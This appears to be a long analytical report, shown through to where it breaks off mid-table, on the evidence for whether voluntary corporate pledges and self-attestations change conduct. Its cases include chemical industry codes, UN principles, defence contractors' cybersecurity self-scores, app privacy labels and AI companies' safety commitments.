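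The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. One practice was "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. A member of the association's board described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

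King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products. Firms that polluted more than expected and firms in dirtier branches of the industry were more likely to belong to the programme.

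Members did not improve faster than other firms. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. In some versions of the analysis, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members, but this result weakened when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The evidence that the code did no good is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

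The association could still cite a fall of nearly half in the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. King and Lenox also considered that the code might have drawn attention to firms that had not joined and pushed them to improve. In that case, comparing members with non-members would understate the code's effect.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for firms' decisions to join.

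Joining the code could protect a dirty firm by making it look like the other members. After an accident, a member could tell a court or a journalist that it had followed accepted industry practice. A firm with a poor record needed this protection more than a clean one, so in the five-quantity model the gain from announcing (*a*) would be larger for dirty firms.

The American nuclear industry also regulated itself through an association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but this one had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite research in which Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason it did better than Responsible Care, since the institute also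 had fewer members and regulation limited competition among them.

### Signing up to the United Nations' principles

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive send a letter, and then reports on its progress each year. Until 2009 a company could go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it. Georg Kell, who ran the Compact, said that it "does not make judgments" and that it made joining easy so that companies with serious problems could take part and learn from others.

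Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether this learning took place. They studied 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined the UN Global Compact. They used ratings that count "strengths" and "concerns" separately. A company can earn a strength by adopting a human rights policy or a recycling programme. Concerns include hazardous waste, substantial emissions and labour controversies, which usually cost more to fix than strengths cost to earn. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns, but not the strengths, correlated with companies' actual pollution.

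Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. After they joined, both increased relative to non-members, by about 1.1 strengths and 0.5 concerns per company. Berliner and Prakash also found the increase in concerns when they compared members with non-members of similar size, profits and industry. They concluded that members took cheap, visible steps while their performance on expensive problems got worse.

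Forty-two companies is a small group, and joining may have attracted campaigners who publicised members' problems. Berliner and Prakash found no sign that members' problems received more scrutiny than other companies' did, but their test could not account for lasting differences between firms. The results give little reason to think that members learned to do better, but they don't prove that membership made companies worse.

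### A statement with nothing to breach

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 181 signatories committed to "deliver value" to employees, communities and other stakeholders as well as shareholders. The statement included no amounts or dates, so an outsider could not show that a company had broken its commitment.

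Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked the signatories' legal records instead. They compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other companies, weighted so that the two groups had similar size, profitability and growth, among other characteristics. In a given year, the signatories were more likely to receive a penalty for breaking federal rules:

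| Type of violation | Signatories compared with similar companies |
|---|---|
| Any | 21.2 percentage points more likely |
| Labour | 14.3 points more likely |
| Environmental | 10.8 points more likely |

The gaps did not shrink after the companies signed. The signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue and spent about 4.4 times as much on lobbying. Companies that signed later, after seeing how the public reacted, did not have significantly worse records than non-signatories, though there were few late signers.

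Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same statement in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. Signatories had better environmental and social ratings than other companies, and their ratings for the treatment of employees and communities later improved. They were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Dammann and Lawrence argue that investors could learn something about a chief executive's values from the decision to sign, because signing carried a greater risk of later public embarrassment for chief executives who did not share the values in the statement.

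Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ratings, but they argue that such ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses, citing evidence that the ratings do not track violations or emissions. Violations are the better measure of conduct here. Companies with more sites and employees have more chances to commit them, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched companies by number of employees. The Russian withdrawals are also real conduct, but they concern one unusual event that the statement did not mention.

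According to research that Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite, nearly all the chief executives signed without asking their boards for approval, so even those who signed sincerely may have committed only themselves.

### Investors who signed the same principles

The Principles for Responsible Investment, which began in 2006 with United Nations support, commit investors to considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. By the end of 2021 their signatories managed more than $120 trillion. From 2018 the organisation set minimum requirements, including a responsible investment policy that covers more than half of a signatory's assets, and gave signatories two years to comply.

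Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, studied actively managed American mutual funds whose managers signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. Over the six quarters after signing, the flow of money into signatories' funds rose by 4.9% per quarter. But the ESG ratings of the companies they held did not improve, even relative to a matched group of non-signatory funds. Some managers may still have pressed companies in private meetings, which the data do not cover.

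Results differed outside the United States. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) covers institutional investors worldwide, including pension funds and insurers as well as mutual funds. Non-American signatories' portfolios had ESG scores about 13% of a standard deviation higher than non-signatories', and the signatories' scores improved after they joined. American signatories' scores were no better than those of non-signatories.

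The American signatories with the worst scores were those that told the organisation they did not use ESG information when picking shares, or did not report on it at all. Their portfolios scored 0.26 standard deviations below those of investors that had never signed. These signatories were more likely to have had poor recent returns, to sell to the general public, to have been involved in ESG incidents and to have joined late. As with Responsible Care, membership seems to have attracted some firms that needed a better image.

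The principles and the reporting system were the same everywhere, so they can't explain the difference between countries. Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest that American investors had more commercial reasons to sign, since only American signatories attracted significantly more money afterwards. American investors were also less sure that the law allowed them to consider ESG issues. When a British legal body clarified in 2013 that investors in Britain could consider these issues, British signatories' scores improved relative to British non-signatories' scores.

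These differences in ratings are modest, and ratings have the same weakness here as in the dispute over the Business Roundtable. A fund can also raise its score by selling its shares in a polluting company, much as a company can meet a climate target by selling a polluting plant.

### What certification added to Responsible Care

Critics of Responsible Care called for outside monitoring. By 2002, according to Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, it had already replaced its old codes with a "modernized management system" and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification.

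This change makes Responsible Care an unusually good test of outside checks, because researchers can compare the same programme with and without them. Berliner and Prakash cited an early result, from a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, as showing that members began to pollute less than non-members once the checks started.

The published study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and adjusted for firms' decisions to join. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could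 have missed a modest improvement, but neither study supports the idea that certification made the programme effective.

Outside certification may fail to reduce emissions when the certifier inspects only a plant's management system. A plant with a written plan for reducing waste, a manager responsible for it and a record of quarterly meetings can truthfully pass even if its emissions rose that year. If the plant also chooses and pays the certifier, the certifier has the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

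Research on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on outside audits, is similarly mixed. Berliner and Prakash describe studies that found American plants that adopted the standard complied better with the Clean Air Act, and another that found certification did not improve British plants' regulatory performance.

The same problem could arise with the AI companies' 2026 accord, which calls for internal standards and external auditors. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team and a testing procedure without establishing that its models are safe.

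### Companies that report their own violations

Some firms volunteer information that could get them penalized. Under a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 1995, a company that finds it has broken an environmental rule can report itself, fix the problem and commit to preventing a recurrence. In return, the agency waives or reduces the penalty. Such a report is more believable than a general pledge, because the company is admitting a specific violation to an agency that can inspect the plant.

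Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a history of poor compliance.

Short and Toffel found that plants that committed under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to follow through than plants that committed without one, which complicates the case for penalties. They suggest that heavy threats can undermine a firm's own motivation to comply. Firms under threat may also have had worse problems or volunteered only to escape a fine.

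Toffel and Short found that companies that reported their own violations went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also moved inspections away from these companies. That is sensible if the companies that report themselves are reliably the careful ones, but self-reporting would become a less reliable sign of care if more dishonest firms confessed to minor violations to keep inspectors away.

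### A promise that satellites could check

In 2006, after Greenpeace linked soy from the Amazon to European supermarkets and fast food, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed to stop buying soy grown on Amazon land deforested after July of that year. They later moved the cut-off for this agreement, known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, to July 2008, in line with Brazil's forest law. The change allowed soy from land cleared in the two years between those dates.

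Brazil's space agency mapped new clearings from satellite images, and analysts checked those areas for soy and matched the fields to farms. The traders stopped buying from the farms on the resulting list, and auditors checked the traders' purchases. An outsider with the satellite images and purchase records could therefore disprove a trader's claim by showing that it had bought soy from a banned farm. Farmers had a strong reason to comply because the participating traders bought most of the region's soy.

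Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, but the soy moratorium was not the only cause. The fall began before the 2006 agreement, and the government was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) separated the moratorium's effect from these other causes by comparing land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, inside and outside the Amazon, before and after the agreement.

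In an invented example, yearly clearing in the Amazon falls by 3 percentage points on land suitable for soy and by 2 points on unsuitable land. The extra 1-point fall might be due to the moratorium or to a lower soy price. Outside the Amazon, where the moratorium doesn't apply, clearing falls by 0.4 points more on suitable land than on unsuitable land. Prices probably explain those 0.4 points, which leaves 0.6 points as the effect of the moratorium.

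The traders' moratorium reduced deforestation by an estimated 0.66 percentage points, give or take 0.32. Over ten years, that is about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved, give or take 9,000. Heilmayr and colleagues stressed that the moratorium depended on public satellite monitoring and land registries.

The main objection is that clearing may have moved elsewhere. A farmer could plant soy on old pasture while the rancher who sold it cleared forest for new pasture. Farmers could also expand in the Cerrado, a savanna south and east of the Amazon that the moratorium did not cover. Such displacement would reduce the moratorium's benefit and, if it reached the comparison region, inflate the estimate of that benefit. Suppose the moratorium prevented 10,000 square kilometres of clearing in the Amazon but caused 3,000 more in a comparison region of the same size. The true gain would be 7,000,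 but subtracting one region's change from the other's would give 13,000. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for displacement and found no clear evidence of it, although small shifts spread across a large region would be hard to detect.

The agreement lasted almost two decades before Brazilian authorities acted against it. In August 2025 Brazil's competition regulator moved to suspend it as a possible cartel of buyers. In January 2026 a law took effect in Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, denying tax benefits to companies in agreements stricter than Brazilian environmental law. That month Abiove, the association of the largest traders, announced that it was withdrawing. Individual traders can still refuse soy from newly cleared land, but the farmers they turn away can now more easily sell to other traders.

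Competition law also limited how Responsible Care could be enforced. King and Lenox noted that antitrust rules often restrict how far an industry's members can punish one another for breaking a shared code. A regulator may see a joint refusal to deal with a rule-breaker as a conspiracy against a competitor or supplier.

### Whether monitoring made the difference

Andrew King, who co-wrote the original Responsible Care study, has argued that effective programmes have outside pressure to discipline members and a clear, impartial way of judging compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The contrast between the Soy Moratorium and the Global Compact fits this view. But firms may accept monitoring only when the promise is easy to keep, in which case closely monitored programmes would succeed more often even if monitoring had no effect.

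The Soy Moratorium partly supports this alternative. The Amazon had plenty of land that ranchers had already cleared, so farmers could grow more soy without cutting down forest. Traders could also buy from other regions. The association withdrew once keeping the promise meant losing tax benefits, although satellites could detect deforestation as well as before. In the five-quantity model, *c*, the cost of acting, had risen while *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach, stayed about the same.

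A better test is to keep the promise the same and change the monitoring. Responsible Care came close to this in 2005, and the result supports the sceptics, at least for certification of management systems. The plants Short and Toffel studied had made similar commitments under different levels of surveillance, and the closely watched ones did better. However, regulators choose which plants to watch, so those plants may have differed in other ways. The randomised experiment in Gujarat avoids this problem and shows that monitoring can change conduct even when firms have not chosen a promise that is easy to keep.

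Gujarat's auditors measured pollution itself and reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Measurement alone had not been enough to make Responsible Care work. The government published members' emissions throughout the 1990s, and King and Lenox used the figures to show that members were doing no better than other firms, but the association expelled no members.

The need for a penalty is less certain than the need to measure the right thing. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, first by 33% and then by 50%. Companies faced no penalty for falling short, but the same public database recorded their releases. Berliner and Prakash cite a study by Khanna and Damon in which participants reduced their emissions more than non-participants. Selection may explain part of that result, and companies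 also knew that the agency could later propose a law requiring the cuts.

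## Security and privacy self-attestations compared with inspections

Often a customer has only a supplier's self-attestation that it encrypts its files and deletes the accounts of employees who leave. A regulator can put a meter in a factory's chimney, and a satellite can photograph a cleared forest, but the customer has no comparable way to check the supplier's security practices.

A customer learns little from a supplier's clean record, because even firms with weak security usually go years without a known breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm with weak security has a 5% chance each year of a breach that becomes public, and a firm with strong security has a 2% chance. After three years, 86% of the weak firms and 94% of the strong ones have had no public breach. A customer who initially thought a supplier had a 50% chance of being weak would lower that estimate only to 48%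 after three years without a public breach. Intruders also try to stay hidden, so some breaches are discovered years later or never.

American defence contractors provide the best test of self-attestations, because government assessors later checked some of the contractors' claims. The government requires these claims and does not publish them, so they are not strictly voluntary disclosures. But for years hardly anyone inspected the contractors, so the results show how accurately firms describe themselves when they don't expect to be checked.

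### The 110 requirements

The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many of these companies hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as the drawings for a weapon part. Those that do must meet the 110 requirements in Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These cover matters such as who can log in, how the company finds and fixes flaws, and what it does after an intrusion.

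Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020), the department's team of cybersecurity assessors. The department mostly relied on companies to state, when they bid for a contract, that they met the requirements, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A rule that took effect in November 2020 also required each company to calculate a score for its own compliance and file it with the department.

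A company starts with 110 points and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap matters. Deductions can total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

In *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, Henderson and Spence (2022) listed the ten requirements that contractors most often failed. The table shows the score of a hypothetical company that fails all ten and meets the other 100.

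| What the company lacks | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Government-validated encryption (it uses ordinary encryption) | 3 |
| Multifactor authentication for ordinary office users (administrators and remote users have it) | 3 |
| A process for finding and correcting system flaws | 5 |
| Periodic risk assessments | 3 |
| Vulnerability scans | 5 |
| Reviews of which events it logs | 1 |
| Alerts when logging fails | 1 |
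| Analysis of the logs | 5 |
| Tests of its plan for responding to an intrusion | 1 |
| A record of how its systems should be configured | 5 |
| **Total** | **32** |

The company's correct score is 110 − 32 = 78. An owner who thinks that any encryption is enough, and that one risk assessment in 2019 counts as "periodic", would honestly file 84. Another owner who wants the contract and doubts that anyone will check could file 110. Both scores would appear in the database as overstatements.

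### What the assessors found

DIBCAC calls a company's own score a Basic assessment. In a Medium assessment, government assessors review the company's security plan and discuss it with staff. In a High assessment, they also verify that the safeguards are in place.

At a conference in September 2022, DIBCAC presented results from its Medium assessments, according to The Net Effect (2022), a consultancy's blog. The companies had given themselves an average score of 56, but the average after the assessments was −58.

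An average score of −58 means the average company lost 168 points. Failing a requirement loses a company at most 5 points, so the average company must have failed at least 34 of the 110 requirements. The ten most common failures account for at most 36 of the lost points, so a few widely misread requirements can't explain most of the shortfall.

Still, the gap probably overstates how bad the companies' security was. A Medium assessment rests on documents and discussion, so a company that scans its network every week but never wrote this into its plan could lose 5 points. The Net Effect's interpretation was that many contractors did not know how to assess themselves. A company could make an honest mistake about encryption, for example, because it can encrypt everything and still fail if the government has not validated the product. It seems less likely that a company would be confused about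 whether its staff use a second login step.

Some errors were too large to blame on one or two misread lines. One company lowered its own score from a perfect 110 to −203; it had first claimed to meet every requirement and then admitted to meeting none. LOGZONE gave itself 110, but assessors scored it at −170, according to Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement* (2026). It later paid to settle a government claim. Even these cases don't prove intent. A small machine shop might give the form to an office manager who assumes that the firm's IT supplier handles everything.

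Other inspections found large gaps. Three-quarters of the 220 contractors that DIBCAC assessed over about three years had not put baseline controls in place and had to agree to a repair plan, its director told README (*Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*). In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported that contractors did not consistently protect sensitive information. Its later audit of research contractors found four that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords.

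None of these figures gives a reliable failure rate for all contractors. The 2019 auditors selected 26 contractors non-randomly, dropped 17 for reasons such as expired contracts, and added one from an earlier audit, leaving ten. DIBCAC may also have focused on companies that handled more sensitive work or looked weaker. But the 114-point shortfall is so large that a more representative sample would probably still show serious overstatement.

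### Whether scoring improved security

Filling in the form may have improved security. A manager who has to answer 110 questions may discover that nobody reads the logs, and fix that. DIBCAC saw scores rise noticeably when companies updated their original ones, according to a blog post by Etactics, a compliance software company. Etactics also noted that companies often did not update their scores after fixing problems, so some old scores were too low.

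MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reported similar results from a more recent survey of 302 contractors. The average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. It had been 94% in 2024.

Scores rose while confidence fell, perhaps because companies preparing for an outside assessment both fixed problems and discovered how strictly an assessor would read the requirements. If so, the approaching inspection explains more of the improvement than the self-score, which companies had been filing for years. The scores could also have risen because companies learned to write better security plans. Contractors reported every figure in the survey themselves, so it can't show whether security improved.

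### Certification, and its suspension

After the 2019 audit, the US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' security claims. It simplified the scheme after complaints about cost and finalised the rules in October 2024. Companies that hold only routine contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with controlled unclassified information must meet 110 requirements, and if the information relates to defence, an outside organisation must assess them every three years. For the most critical information, the department adds 24 requirements and has its own assessment centre, DIBCAC, do the assessment.

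CMMC mainly changed who checks companies' existing safeguards, much as Responsible Care did when it brought in certifiers in 2005. For most companies, it added no new safeguards. In principle, CMMC is the better test of the two because its assessors would look for particular safeguards as well as a management system.

The Defense Department's third-party assessment program had a usual weakness of such programs, in that companies hire their own assessors. README reported that some of the firms hoping to become assessors had helped fund the body that would accredit them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* later found problems in how the department vetted assessors, and warned that unqualified assessors could let companies with inadequate security win contracts.

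There were also few assessors. In 2021 a department official estimated that about 40,000 companies would need an outside assessment. By December 2025 the accreditation body had authorised 92 organisations to carry them out, according to GAO. To cover 40,000 companies every three years, each organisation would have to assess about 145 a year. GAO found that the department had not worked out what to do if capacity fell short.

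The self-assessment phase began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended that second phase, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and contracts. The department now enforces the 110 requirements through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments, a system close to the one that produced the inflated scores.

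Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. More than half of the over 1,100 responses to a public consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since many responses came from companies that would have had to pay.

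The department and the companies often meant different things by "cost". The department had estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, of which the assessor would receive only $31,000. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this figure assumes the company already meets the 110 requirements. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises a Federal News Network investigation, reports that companies describing their costs to the consultation often mentioned software licences and specialised systems. These are largely costs of meeting the requirements rather than of proving that a company meets them.

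Some of these costs recur every year even for a company in full compliance. Complaints about the other costs are further evidence that companies had attested to safeguards they had not yet bought. In the five-quantity model, these companies had for years collected *a*, the gain from announcing, without paying *c*. Certification could raise *p*, the chance that somebody notices.

By the end of October a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, including clearer guidance for assessors and a possible narrower restart of the second phase, but the department had approved none of them. Large contractors may keep demanding certificates from their suppliers because, as CSIS points out, they can treat the certificates as a kind of insurance.

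MeriTalk reported that 24% of contractors surveyed after the suspension had moved money to cybersecurity work outside CMMC. This early sign of their reaction could mean better or worse security, depending on what they bought. The survey also found that 96% were confident their self-score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score on file. So at least 36% were confident about a score they had not submitted or had allowed to lapse.

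### A pledge to make measurable progress

In May 2024, software makers took on a lighter commitment by signing a voluntary pledge from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies and public bodies on digital security. The pledge launched with 68 companies, and CISA later counted more than 250 signatories.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals. Outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

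| Goal | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Increase the use of multifactor authentication | Whether a product offers it, but usually not how many customers use it |
| Reduce default passwords | Almost everything, by buying the product |
| Reduce whole classes of vulnerability | Part of the picture, from flaws that become public |
| Get more customers to install patches | Part of the picture, by scanning devices on the internet |
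| Publish a policy for people who report flaws | Everything, on the company's website |
| Publish fuller vulnerability records | Everything, in a public database |
| Give customers better evidence of intrusions | Most of it, from the product and its manual |

Companies that signed the pledge agreed to show measurable progress within a year. The pledge therefore has a deadline, which many corporate promises lack, but it sets no minimum amount of progress. A company that raised the share of customers using multifactor authentication from 10% to 12% would have made measurable progress, and so would one that raised it from 10% to 90%. A company already at 99% would have trouble showing any progress.

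The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* reports that, six months into the pledge, companies said they had made significant improvements. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to what signatories published. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, wrote about account security, audit logs and reducing classes of vulnerability. Microsoft's entries include an instruction to customers to turn on multifactor authentication by 15 October 2024.

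Microsoft's change was real and visible to customers. But Microsoft had started a company-wide security programme in November 2023, six months before the pledge, so it may well have made the change anyway. Jack Cable, the CISA official who worked on the pledge, told The Record he thought it helped companies make incremental improvements faster. That is plausible, particularly where an engineer could use the pledge to win an argument about priorities, but the evidence would have to come from inside the companies.

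CISA tracked progress and held workshops, but it chose not to remove companies that fell behind. Signatories that did nothing therefore stayed on the list with those that had done a lot. The UN Global Compact at least removed members that stopped reporting.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of signatories with similar companies that did not sign. For the sixth goal, a researcher could make one with the public database of vulnerabilities, applying difference-in-differences to the completeness of each company's records before and after May 2024. The progress reports show that some signatories improved and wrote about it, but we would also expect this if the companies that signed were already more likely to improve.

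### The form for federal software suppliers

In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use only software whose makers attested that they had followed secure development practices. A standard form came out in March 2024. A senior employee signed it to confirm, among other things, that the company built its software in protected environments and checked it for vulnerabilities. A company could choose to submit an outside assessment instead.

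The form had more force than the pledge because a company could face legal trouble for signing falsely and could lose federal customers for refusing to sign. It may also have led some executives to ask their engineers new questions. But the person who signs for a large software company can't know what all of its thousands of developers do.

In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stronger system in which CISA would check the attestations. President Trump cancelled those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the general requirement and left each agency to decide whether to use the form.

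The government dropped the requirement after less than two years. No one had published a check of whether companies did what their signed forms said, like the checks DIBCAC made of contractors. There is no good evidence that the attestations were false or that they made software safer.

### Privacy labels and the data that apps send

Privacy claims about phone apps are easier to test than most security claims, since a researcher can install an app and record what it transmits. Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for new and updated apps since December 2020. Google added a similar "Data Safety" section, which developers also fill in themselves, to its app store in 2022.

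Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, ran 1,687 iPhone apps from the German App Store on phones loaded with invented personal data. They opened each app without interacting with it and compared its network traffic with its privacy label. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that the label did not declare.

The true error rate was probably higher than 16%, because many apps collect most of their data after the user creates an account, searches for something or agrees to a request, and the researchers did none of these things. Errors at this rate in the first moments of use also suggest that Apple did not verify the labels before publishing them.

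In *See No Evil*, Mozilla (2023), the maker of the Firefox browser, checked 40 of the most popular apps on Google's store by comparing their Data Safety entries with the companies' own privacy policies. It rated the entries of 16 apps "poor" and those of 15 more as needing improvement, so 31 of the 40 (78%) had notable discrepancies. Six were acceptable, and three apps had not completed the form. Mozilla did not measure the data the apps sent. Google objected that a privacy policy may cover all of a company's products, whereas an entry describes a single app. The 78% and the 16% therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is not evidence that Android developers are less honest.

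Google's definitions cause some of the confusion. A developer who passes data to a company that processes it on the developer's behalf does not have to call this "sharing". A user who reads "no data shared" might reasonably but wrongly believe that the data goes to nobody else, even though the developer filled in the form correctly.

Developers also misunderstand the forms. *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022) describes interviews in which 12 iPhone developers filled in labels for their own apps. They declared data that Apple's definitions excluded and left out data that they should have declared. Declaring too much makes an app look worse, so a wish to look good can't explain that error. Developers often build apps with ready-made code from advertising or analytics companies, and may not know what data that code sends.

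The interviews had only 12 volunteers, so they show that honest mistakes happen but not what share of the 276 apps those mistakes explain. A regulator could learn more by telling developers about the discrepancy and checking again a few months later. Developers who had made a mistake could correct the label or remove the code, and those who did neither could no longer claim it was an honest mistake.

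Neither Koch and colleagues nor Mozilla followed apps from before the labels existed, so their work can't show whether labels led developers to collect less data. Some developers may have dropped a tracking tool when they saw how long their label would be, while others could have kept the tool and shortened the label.

### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

Websites can also pay an outside organisation to vouch for them. In the 2000s many displayed a seal from TRUSTe certifying that their privacy policies met TRUSTe's standards. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He used ratings of roughly half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads.

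SiteAdvisor's tests marked 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less if it displayed the TRUSTe seal.

The tests covered more than privacy, and TRUSTe could answer that it had never certified a site's downloads or email practices. A site could publish an accurate privacy policy that allowed it to send a lot of spam. But visitors who saw a badge with the word "trust" in it were unlikely to make that distinction.

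Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy something are the ones a careful seller would turn away. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, but an unknown site with something to hide may gain a lot, as a dirty chemical firm could from joining Responsible Care. If Edelman is right, the difference could come entirely from which sites applied, without the seal making any of them worse.

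Stricter entry rules seem to have reduced the problem. Edelman found no such pattern for the privacy seal of the Better Business Bureau, a business association that checked applicants' complaint records. TRUSTe, another seal provider, allegedly did not make all the checks it promised. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its yearly recertification of sites in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

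## Scorecards of AI companies' safety commitments

Most of the evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety promises comes from scorecards, which researchers and campaign groups compile mainly from documents the companies publish. No outside body has inspected the whole industry's promises the way government assessors inspected defence contractors' security claims. Several scorecards cover the joint promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

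### Two sets of joint promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. They promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
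3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
7. research the risks that AI poses to society
8. support work on major problems such as climate change and cancer

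The document provided no way to monitor compliance, and some of its wording was too broad for anyone to show a breach. The seventh commitment, for example, has companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a signatory that never built one could argue that the commitments did not apply to it. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

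The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are more specific. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Companies also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds.

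Anyone could check on the day of the Paris summit whether a company had kept its promise to publish a framework. The promise to hold back a model if it proves dangerous is much harder to check, because each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. A company that found a threshold inconvenient could therefore raise it, publish an explanation and arguably still comply with the Seoul text.

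### What companies published about their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

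| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
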